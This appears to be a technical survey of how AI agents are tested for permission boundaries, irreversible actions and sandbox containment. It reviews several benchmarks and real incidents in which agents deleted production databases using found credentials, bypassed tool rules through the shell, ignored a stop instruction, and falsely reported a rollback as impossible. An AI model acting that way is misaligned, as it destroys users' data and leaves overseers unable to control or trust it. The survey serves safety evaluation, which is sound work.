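Even a benchmark that enforces privileges can leave out many permission boundaries. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, which keeps coding agents away from the system that grades them. To grade a solution, SplitBench rebuilds the agent's files in a fresh environment, keeping only each file's content, type and executable setting. It therefore excludes tasks that depend on who owns a file or who may read it. Its network rules specify which destinations an agent may contact but not what it may do there.

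### The customer-records task with permissions

This invented permission table for the customer-records task compares the rights an agent would have in a flat test, the rights a careful company might grant, and the rights the task needs.

| Right | Flat test | Company's account | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read names, addresses and phone numbers | All branches | European branch | European branch |
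| Read payment details | Yes | No | No |
| Merge records | All branches | European branch | European branch |
| Delete the customer table | Yes | No | No |
| Send email | To anyone | To any European customer | To customers whose records changed |
| Change the account's own rights | Yes | No | No |

An account's excess is the set of rights it has been granted but doesn't need, and its shortfall is the set of rights it needs but hasn't been granted. The flat account has no shortfall, but its excess includes access to payment details and other branches, the ability to delete tables, and control over its own rights. The company's account has a small excess, because it can email European customers whom the merge didn't affect. If the company had forgotten to grant email access, the account would have a shortfall, and the agent couldn't finish without asking for that access.

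Suppose that in two runs of the task, the agent finds two records for an M. Keller at the same address and has to decide whether they belong to one person. In the first run, it compares the phone numbers, which match. In the second, it opens the payment details and sees the same card on both records. Both times, it merges the records correctly and sends the right email. The final databases are identical, so both runs get full marks in the flat test.

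Under the company's rules, the first run goes as before, but in the second the agent is denied access to the payment details. It might then fall back on the phone numbers or ask Priya. It might also log in with an administrator's password that a colleague once pasted into a customer note. The tester can mark the payment lookup as a violation in the flat test's log, but can't tell from that log how the agent would have responded to a refusal. To find out, the tester has to enforce the rule and run the task again.

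The two runs also show why the rights a task needs depend on how the agent does it. A program that trims permissions to fit the second run would conclude that the agent needs payment details, because that plan can't work without them. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

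A(π) ⊆ G,

meaning that every permission in the plan is already among those granted. Only if the search finds no such plan should it propose a wider grant or a reduced version of the task, or go back to the user for clarification.

### Technical reach and authorization

An open network route or a valid password gives an agent technical reach, meaning that it is able to connect or log in, but neither shows that anyone authorized it to do so. The password in the customer note works because nobody changed it, but nobody decided that the merge agent could use it. An agent can also have authorization without access. If Priya authorizes the agent to check a payment record that its account can't open, it should ask an administrator for access instead of finding another way in.

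*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that tests what agents do when they are able to take an action but not authorized to. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. Without authorization, the agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

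The sandbox deliberately leaves the unauthorized action possible, and the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers questions but doesn't volunteer where the boundary lies. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent harnesses. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations, and more reasoning effort hardly changed the average.

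On AuthorizationBench's matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action did direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't. A grader that checks only for harm would miss the second group. The 19.2% overstepping rate doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the tasks come from known failures. The simulated user turns down an unauthorized action if the agent proposes it first, but no access control blocks the action, so the benchmark doesn't show how agents respond when a system refuses a call.

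Many testers state the boundary in the prompt, which tells the agent what is forbidden without removing its ability to do it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models follow such rules under pressure. Each model had to draft a tool call for a product offer and could see an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The benchmark's policy barred it from including any of these details in the call. In most sessions, the surrounding material suggested that the product launch required them. Dong and colleagues ran each of five models once on every combination of six pressure levels and four levels of policy wording, for 120 sessions.

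In half of the sessions, the model made a call that included at least one protected detail. In a quarter of all sessions the model saw no rule, so those results measure oversharing rather than disobedience. Models leaked in 40 of the 90 sessions with a visible rule. With the strictest wording, which explicitly put the rule above any competing claim, neither DeepSeek model leaked in any of its six sessions, but the three Claude models together leaked in 8 of 18.

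Leak rates for individual models ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%. The lowest rate, for Claude Haiku 4.5, is misleading because the model returned a readable tool call in only 14 of its 24 sessions, and the scoring counted the other ten as free of leaks. Of the 14 readable calls, 5 (36%) leaked. The samples are small, and Dong and colleagues captured the calls without sending them, so a check between the model and the tool could have stopped every leak.

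Models can follow written permission rules very well when nobody urges them to break the rules. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models explicit policies to apply and found balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on each kind of decision, between 97.3% and 100%. The models and tasks differed from those in Dong and colleagues' sessions, but the pressure in those sessions probably explains much of the contrast. Checking that an agent obeys a stated rule without such pressure therefore tests only the easier case.

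### Taking more access than the task needs

An agent can stay within its authorization and still use more power than necessary. Yang, Bu and colleagues built ToolPrivBench to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that could all complete the task, three with low privileges and three with high privileges. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar while another can also read emails and files. The low-privilege tools sometimes fail with temporary faults such as connection errors, and the agent has up to five turns. The benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if the agent calls a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

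Six of the 11 models chose a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one low-privilege tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. A tester who looked only at the agent's first choice would have missed most of these escalations. Some are defensible, since an engineer whose first two tools had failed might also try the third one that looked most likely to work. The tool failures were unrelated to permissions, so the results don't show whether the same models would escalate after an explicit refusal.

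*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested in two stages how ten models chose tools and skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task. Both were sorted into five privilege levels that the models couldn't see. In the first stage, the models had to choose the least powerful skill that would do the job, and their failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% on 600 requests. In the second, they received the right skill and had to choose tools within its limits, and their failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6% on 1,543 requests.

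The second range overstates how often models took more power than they needed. FORTIS labels any selection with a tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, so a model that adds one harmless extra tool fails just like one that asks for administrative control. Some failures were empty or unreadable answers, which made up 22.8% of GPT-5.4's second-stage results. The first-stage prompt also didn't tell the models to prefer the least powerful option. The result still matters for any company that relies on written skill descriptions to keep agents within bounds.

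### Asking before acting

DelegationBench tests whether an agent asks for permission when it should. If a user tells it to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, moving a thumbnail to the trash seems reasonable, but the agent may need to ask before deleting it permanently. Pochampally wrote 156 such scenarios and gave them to ten models. In one part of the study, the models saw a proposed action and chose to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In another, they carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools.

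Every model asked for permission less often when it had to do the work itself than when it was shown a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, so a questionnaire about permissions would have made it look far more careful than it was. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models with tools didn't see the proposed action, and some may have chosen a milder one that needed no permission.

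It is also hard to say how often an agent should ask. Three people labelled the scenarios and agreed only moderately about when the agent should act without asking. A majority still favoured acting in 8 of 12 cases where the user hadn't requested the action. But when the models judged a proposed action in those cases, they almost always held back.

AuthorizationBench offers some evidence that asking the user helps agents stay within their permissions. Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and agents careful enough to ask may also be careful in other ways. A test without a simulated user would make it harder to distinguish agents that ask from those that don't.

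### The Singapore–Korea test

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes looked for similar failures in ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. Baek, Noh and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each institute wrote six scenarios, on jobs such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. They looked for five kinds of failure, including collecting more data than a task requires and accessing systems or records outside the task's boundary.

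Most of the tools were mock servers or local copies of real software, filled with both relevant and irrelevant data. The Slack messaging tool connected to a real workspace. Each institute built its own test system and ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each of three models, making 720 runs across both institutes. A fourth model played the user and judged each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety.

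Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of scenarios and the institute. Agents usually met most of the criteria, so many of the failed runs had only one or two faults. But completing the task didn't reliably mean that an agent had handled the data properly. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and wants to know the supplier's name and prices. This is a confused-deputy problem, because the agent can open supplier records that the customer can't. In Singapore's runs of this scenario, two of the models met all the correctness criteria but broke at least one safety criterion every time.

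Baek and colleagues also recorded how often an agent never reached the point where a safety criterion applied. In one run, an agent had to summarise software issues and remove sensitive details, but it read only the issues' titles. The judge model counted this as safe handling, while a human reviewer said the agent's ability to remove the details hadn't been tested. For one model, 19.1% of the safety criteria in one set of scenarios didn't apply for reasons like this.

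The boundaries in this test existed only in the instructions and the scoring criteria. The tools returned whatever the agent requested, including records it had no reason to open. Baek and colleagues could therefore observe agents reading or disclosing too much, but not how they would respond if they were denied access to a record.

### Are realistic permissions too specific?

Benchmark designers can fairly reply that detailed permissions tie a test to one organisation. Priya's branch, the Friday deadline and the closed payment records belong to one invented company. An agent that does well under that company's rules might do badly under another's, and scores from tests based on different companies would be hard to compare.

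This objection is strongest when the score depends on finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It found no single smallest set for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to many of Microsoft's services, or for 3.2% of Google tasks. The competing sets always authorized different operations. A benchmark that accepts only one set would penalise an agent for choosing another that is just as narrow. Ranking permissions by level often doesn't single out one set either. For example, Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 11. ToolPrivBench and FORTIS avoid this problem by inventing tools that can be clearly ranked by power,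 which makes scoring easier but real permissions harder to represent.

The objection that tests must model a particular company is much weaker when they measure how agents handle refused access. *Permission Denied* (2026) presents Boundary-Bench, which adds limits on network access, files and privileges to an existing coding benchmark. The operating system enforces the limits, and each type of access can be open, restricted or locked. The agent gets no warning of the limits, and the tester compares its success and costs with those of an unrestricted run. Both runs use the coding benchmark's tasks, so no one has to model a particular company.

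Test designers can also borrow existing rules. Jing and colleagues took 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that evaluate access policies. The examples cover 47 applications, and the policy systems supply the correct answers. In one example, Bob owns a document inside a folder but has no right to view the folder. Jing and colleagues used these cases to test models that review an agent's actions, so their results don't show how agents behave. But a tester could build the same rules into an environment where an agent works.

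In another part of their benchmark, Jing and colleagues kept the operation the same and changed only the evidence that it was authorized. A refund, for instance, might be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once the delegation was withdrawn. Half of the cases were lawful, so a reviewer that blocked everything would fail half the test. In one run, a small model let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly refused only 22. The other 58 stopped because the system couldn't read the model's answer. The model also let through only 10 of the 80 lawful operations. Tests of agents need the same pairing of lawful and forbidden cases, because an agent that never opens the payment records may be respecting the rule or may be unable to find them.

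Independent test systems can produce different scores even without detailed permissions. On Singapore's scenarios, one model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's. Almost all of that difference came from correctness, since 100% of runs were fully safe in one system and 98.3% in the other. For all three models and both sets of scenarios, the institutes' figures for fully safe runs differed by at most 7.5 percentage points. Safety scores can apparently stay similar despite some differences in set-up, but nobody has repeated this comparison with enforced permissions.

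A company about to deploy an agent is better off with a test built around its own organisation. It needs to know what the agent will do when the company's database rejects a call, and it can't learn that from a score designed for comparing agents.

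## Irreversible actions and how they are tested

If the agent in the customer-records task deletes the customer table, the damage depends on how much the company can recover. A backup from an hour ago limits the loss to an hour's work, which staff can re-enter, but without any backup the records are gone. A realistic test of destructive actions therefore has to include the company's means of recovery and let the agent damage those too.

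### When an action is reversible

An action is reversible if some available sequence of actions restores the earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a definition of reachability that makes this exact. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π P(N_π(x; y) < ∞),

where π is a policy, N_π(x; y) is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y, and P is a probability. R is the best available chance of ever getting from x to y. If an action takes the database from state s to state t, it is fully reversible when R(t; s) = 1 and irreversible when R(t; s) = 0. If the company has a single attempt at a restore that works nine times in ten, R(t; s) is 0.9.

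To use this definition in a company, the tester has to decide whose actions count as available. Krakovna and colleagues count only the agent's own, but an administrator may be able to restore a backup that the agent can't open. The tester also has to decide which parts of the state matter, because every action is followed by changes that can't be reversed, such as clocks advancing and logs growing.

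Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, offer a more practical scheme with four classes, modelled on how database designers handle long transactions:

- **No change:** the action leaves the world as it was, like reading a file.
- **Exactly undoable:** another action cancels it completely, as unsetting a flag cancels setting it.
- **Compensable:** nothing cancels it, but a later action makes the result acceptable, such as a correction after a mistaken email.
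- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data belongs here.

Zhai and colleagues call actions that change nothing "idempotent" and define the term with a formula in which doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also satisfies that formula, even though it changes the world, so their verbal definition, that the action does not modify the world, is safer. They also use "irreversible" more narrowly than usual, because they count a sent email as compensable rather than irreversible if a correction is good enough.

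The steps of the customer-records task fall into these classes as follows:

| Step | Circumstances | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates | The search only reads records | No change |
| Merge two records | The database keeps both originals | Exactly undoable |
| Merge two records | Only last night's backup has the originals | Compensable |
| Email a customer about a wrong merge | The customer reads it | Compensable |
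| Email one customer's address to another | The recipient reads it | Irreversible |
| Delete the customer table | The provider waits 48 hours before erasing it | Exactly undoable |
| Delete the customer table | Last night's backup is intact | Compensable |
| Delete the customer table | No backup exists, or the same call erases it | Irreversible |

The agent makes the same tool call in all three deletion rows. A deletion is reversible only while a backup exists that the agent has no permission to change. If the agent can delete backups too, it can make a recoverable mistake permanent with its next call. The backup need not have been set up for this purpose. A law professor used Dropbox to recover the syllabus and lecture notes that Claude had deleted while checking page numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire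 syllabus*.

Zhai and colleagues nevertheless classify reversibility by tool. They define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of its tools that are exactly undoable or change nothing, and they claim that a run of n steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions that cannot be exactly undone. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with tools for searching, merging, emailing and deleting might have ρ = 0.5, which would predict an average of at least 50 emails and deletions in 100 steps, but the agent would probably spend most of those steps searching.

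The StreamBench benchmark uses simulated tools with fixed class labels, so forgetting to renew a backup can't make a deletion irreversible. To test that case, testers would have to put the backup in the environment with its own permissions, and make it outdated or leave it out in some runs.

### Two older measures of side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, worked on unintended side effects before language-model agents existed. They wanted to discourage damage without listing every kind in advance. Two of their methods, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, subtract a penalty for side effects from the task reward.

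Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises the agent for closing off states that would otherwise have remained possible. If c is the current state and b is the baseline, meaning the state to compare it with, the penalty is

d(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

The sum runs over every state s in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. R(b; s) − R(c; s) measures how much harder state s has become to reach. Taking the maximum with zero excludes any state that has become easier to reach. The agent then receives r − βd, where r is the task reward and β sets the weight of the penalty d.

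Suppose the database has only three states: duplicated, merged and deleted. The agent can merge or delete, and can undo neither. From "duplicated" it can reach all three states (counting the one it is in), from "merged" two, and from "deleted" one. With "duplicated" as the baseline, the penalty is 1/3 for merging and 2/3 for deleting. A cruder penalty that checked only whether the agent could return to the start would be 1 for both. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid this because an agent that had broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking a hundred. If the database gains a tool that splits merged records, the penalty for merging falls to zero.

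A penalty for side effects can create strange incentives, depending on the baseline used to measure them. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. In a small simulated sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. A customer-records agent might similarly prevent a colleague from closing an account. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another simulation, it rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives, provided that the comparison looks far enough ahead to catch delayed effects, such as an email scheduled for tomorrow.

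Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could collect on goal i, with later rewards counting a little less, if it took action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then

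PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the ordinary task reward, SCALE keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. In this invented example, the task reward is 1 for any action that gets rid of the duplicates, and λ is 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*:

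| | Do nothing | Merge | Delete the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward for answering order queries | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Best reward for sending a newsletter | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| PENALTY | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| PENALTY / SCALE | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R_AUP | 0 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Merging now scores higher than deleting, although both earn the same task reward. The improvement in the newsletter goal counts against the agent because the formula uses absolute differences. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and they wanted to penalize that. The table also shows a weakness, since deleting still scores higher than doing nothing. Raising λ above 1 would fix this, but in their tests, agents with λ above 1 never finished a task by reaching the goal.

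Random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well. In one gridworld, a small simulated board of squares, five were enough to stop the agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life, still concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in big, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent avoided many side effects with modest overhead.

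Both measures are much harder to apply to a company's software than to a game board. A database with only 1,000 yes-or-no fields has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, so nobody can compute the sum over S directly. Both measures also need a prediction of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which in a company includes what the staff would have done. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so losing the ability to restore an old typing error can be penalized as heavily as losing an unpaid invoice. It may also miss the harm from an email that reveals a customer's address, because every database state may still be reachable. The comparison with inaction is still useful to testers, who can often make it by starting two copies of the environment and leaving the agent out of one.

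### Scoring harm that a reset would hide

Resetting the test environment after each run limits the effect of a permanent loss to that run. Suppose an agent destroys the customer table in 1% of runs and does its job in the rest. With resets, it completes 99% of tasks. In a company without backups, every task after the loss of the table would fail too. If the agent worked through 100 tasks on the same database, the chance of the table surviving them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the agent would complete about 63 tasks on average.

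A tester can directly measure how damage from one task affects later tasks by running them in sequence on one copy of the database and resetting it only at the end. However, a single early failure makes the rest of the sequence unusable, so separate runs yield more information about the failure. With either method, the tester has to record the damage in the score before the reset erases it.

The most direct method is to compare the state before and after each run. For the customer-records task, the tester lists the merges that should happen and the changes that are acceptable, such as new log entries, and treats every other difference as an unintended side effect. The comparison should include the backups, because an agent that leaves the table alone but deletes last night's copy has made it harder for the company to recover from a later mistake. The comparison misses some harms. If the agent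 deletes the table and then rebuilds it perfectly, the two states match, although in deployment the staff would have had no records in between. The tester needs the log of calls to catch this, and the mail log to catch disclosures.

Testers also need to weight the differences they count, because some matter far more than others. Suppose one agent sends 20 needless emails in 1,000 runs, while another sends none but permanently deletes the customer table once. A count of incidents makes the second agent look twenty times safer. If the tester gives an email a weight of 1 and the deletion a weight of 1,000, the second agent looks fifty times worse. The weights are a judgement about what the company can bear, so the tester should also publish the unweighted counts to let other companies apply their own weights.

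The score should also give credit for stopping to ask. A grader that checks only for finished work fails an agent that pauses before a deletion, and so favours one that goes ahead. When a user's request is well-meant but unclear, *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as safe if the agent either finishes the task with suitable precautions or pauses for confirmation. Asking should earn credit only if it comes before the deletion. An agent could also earn this credit by asking about everything, so the test needs some tasks where asking is unnecessary and lowers the score.

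### Recognising a danger and causing it anyway

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking an agent whether a described destructive action is dangerous, though an easier test, is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The researchers ran several agents on ToolEmu's emulated test cases and collected 934 transcripts. An automatic judge picked out 524 that contained a risky action. Removing duplicates and checking the rest by hand left 328, and the researchers turned each into three tests.

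In the knowledge test, the model reads a short description of a situation and says whether it is risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk wants more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. In the identification test, the model does the same with the full transcript, including tool calls and their results. For the execution test, Tang and colleagues cut the transcript off just before the risky action and have the model continue as the agent. A judge rates its next actions from 0 to 3 for the likelihood and severity of harm, and only a 3, meaning completely safe, counts as a pass.

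| Test | Pass rates across models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Above 98% | Near 100% |
| Identification | 60.3–88.4% | 78.2% |
| Execution | 4.8–25.6% | 13.3% |

These figures exaggerate the contrast. Every case in the first two tests is risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would get full marks. The execution test uses only situations in which some agent had already done something risky, and it fails actions with minor faults as well as disastrous ones. The 13.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often these agents acted safely in general. The models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also old by now.

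Another part of the study is better evidence that the models had knowledge they weren't using. Tang and colleagues had the same model act as a separate verifier, which received a general description of each action the agent proposed and could object before the agent went ahead. Across eight models, the verifier raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14.0% to 69.3%. Telling the agent to be careful raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 18.3% to 55.2%, while the verifier raised it to 79.6%. A verifier that objected to almost everything would also score well on this test, because the set contains no safe actions for it to block by mistake.

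LPS-Bench tests newer models on longer tasks, but the models aren't asked separately whether an action is dangerous. Its 570 cases cover 65 scenarios and nine kinds of risk. The tools are mocked, and a judge model reads the full record of each run. In one case, a user wants a whole row of theatre seats for "the product leads", paid for with the card from last time. The agent completes the booking even though the account has three saved cards and nothing specifies who the product leads are.

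In ambiguous cases like this, the 13 agents behaved safely in 7.35% of runs on average, less often than under any of the five kinds of deliberate attack. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe in 95.77% of runs on average across the attacks but in only 5.88% of the ambiguous cases, so its caution evidently depended on the kind of danger it faced. Prompting agents to watch for ambiguity and high stakes, and to pause for confirmation, brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

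The judge model seems fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 216 runs and agreed on 210, and the judge gave the same label on 202 of those. But the score for any one model may be unstable. When Chen and colleagues reran ten of the ambiguous cases for a side experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's safe rate was 60%. Either those ten were unusually easy or results vary between runs of the same case. The low average across 13 models is harder to attribute to such variation, though a real user would probably have accepted some of the assumptions counted as unsafe.

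### Data lost in deployment

The best-known loss happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where an agent builds software for its users. The agent deleted the contents of user Jason Lemkin's live production database. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible. He also acknowledged complaints about the lack of a proper "code freeze", a period in which nobody changes the software.

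In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and all earlier versions had been destroyed, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. A user who believed the agent would have permanently lost recoverable data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. An ordinary test gives the agent one disposable database, so there is no live database it could mistake for a test one. Such tests also rarely check whether the agent describes the recovery options correctly after an accident.

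PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database when a coding agent deleted it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single call. The volume held both the production database and Railway's ordinary backups of the volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

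PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, while Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the full database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the provider's account: users who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used erased volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface.

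Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same interface eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that this kind of deletion was immediate and permanent. So Railway treated the same deletion as reversible or irreversible depending on the interface used, and it recovered PocketOS's data after a deletion of the kind its employee had called permanent.

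Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane, who created it to manage web addresses, maintains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did have tokens limited to one project, but concedes that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Both sides have something to lose, but they agree on the facts that matter for testing. The agent found a forgotten credential that could do far more than its purpose required, and the same call could also reach the backups. A test with one account and no stray credentials would have missed both conditions.

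When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. This fits the gap that Tang and colleagues measured between knowing a rule and following it. The explanation isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such explanations afterwards, from the same transcript that anyone else can read.

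In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, a course platform. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, an agent that was supposed to be cleaning up duplicates ran a command in Terraform, a program that creates and destroys servers, networks and databases. Fortune (2026) traces the error to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the software with incorrect information about what was real and what was safe to delete. The recovery snapshots were also deleted, according to Tom's Hardware, though Grigorev eventually got the database restored. An ordinary test would not have included this mismatch between the tool's records and the real system, because testers normally build both together and make sure they agree.

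In two less well-documented cases, agents deleted real data despite sensible precautions. A developer told an agent to work only on copies of his files. The test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the originals. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* took the story from a Reddit post that is no longer online. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an OpenClaw agent on a test email account, where it worked properly. When she moved it to her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and carried on after she told it to stop, according to the second-hand summary in 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

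### How many clean runs are enough

These losses became news because they are unusual, and nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble. Even if only one task in 10,000 deleted a table, a company that gives its agents a million tasks a year would lose a hundred tables. Showing in advance that the rate is lower than that takes a large test.

If the true chance of a deletion is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

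(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 runs without a deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After no failures in all 570 LPS-Bench cases, it could still be as high as about 0.5%, or one in 190. To lower this upper bound to one in 10,000, the tester needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound for n runs rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs to reach one in 10,000.

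The computing time is manageable. If each run takes five minutes, 30,000 runs take 2,500 hours, or about a day on a hundred machines. Making the runs independent is harder. Suppose the tester writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the scenario largely determines whether the agent deletes the table, the repetitions add little information, and the test is closer to 1,000 independent runs, which give a bound of 0.3%. At the roughly three hours of labour per task that RiOSWorld required, writing 30,000 different scenarios would take about 90,000 hours.

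The bound also assumes that runs graded as clean contain no deletions, but a grader can miss some. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The runs must be representative as well, and here more computing time doesn't help. If no test scenario contains a forgotten administrator's token, 30,000 clean runs put no limit on what the agent would do with one. The tester can deal with this by splitting the risk into two factors:

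P(harm) = P(condition) × P(harm | condition).

If a search of the company's systems suggests that an agent encounters a forgotten token in one task out of 100, the tester can put one in every run. About 300 runs without a failure then bound the agent's failure rate in that situation at 1%, and the risk from forgotten tokens at about one in 10,000 tasks. This takes a hundredth of the runs needed without planting tokens, but it depends on the estimate of how common they are and covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Another danger, such as a folder with a hidden link to the live files, needs its own 300 runs.

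## How sandboxes contain side effects

A tester who plants a seemingly forgotten administrator token in 300 runs expects some agents to use it. When an agent does, the sandbox must keep the effects inside the test. Most sandboxes use several layers of containment because each layer checks a different feature of an action and misses others.

### One command through seven layers

Suppose the agent in the customer-records task writes a short Python script, tidy.py, and asks to run it. The script deletes some old export files, deletes the customer table to build a clean one, and emails the affected customers.

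The request first reaches the tool interface, where the harness can refuse it or ask the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compares this step in six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A harness can enforce detailed rules on tools it implements itself, such as a file-editing tool. But all six products also have a shell tool, which runs any command the agent writes, and most of them screen those commands by comparing the text with a list of patterns. In this case the command only says to run tidy.py, so no pattern can reveal that the script deletes a table. The harness might ask the user for approval, but the user would see only the same command.

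Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, rules on the built-in tools failed because agents could bypass them through the shell, and in 52 a filter incorrectly predicted what a command would do. Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, so they show how these guardrails fail but not how often.

If the harness passes the command on, the operating system can apply file-system limits, which let a program read and write only in chosen folders. The limits apply however the program tries to access a file, so they stop tidy.py from deleting exports outside those folders. They don't protect the files the agent is supposed to work on. According to Zhong and colleagues, the harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of incidents and demonstrated attacks, so strict limits would not have prevented the harm in the other 58%. Strict limits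 also break legitimate work such as building a program, and several products then offer to rerun the command without the sandbox.

Process isolation gives the script its own view of the running programs, user accounts and network connections, so it can't shut down the database server or interfere with a colleague's program. But it can still corrupt a shared file that one of those programs will read later.

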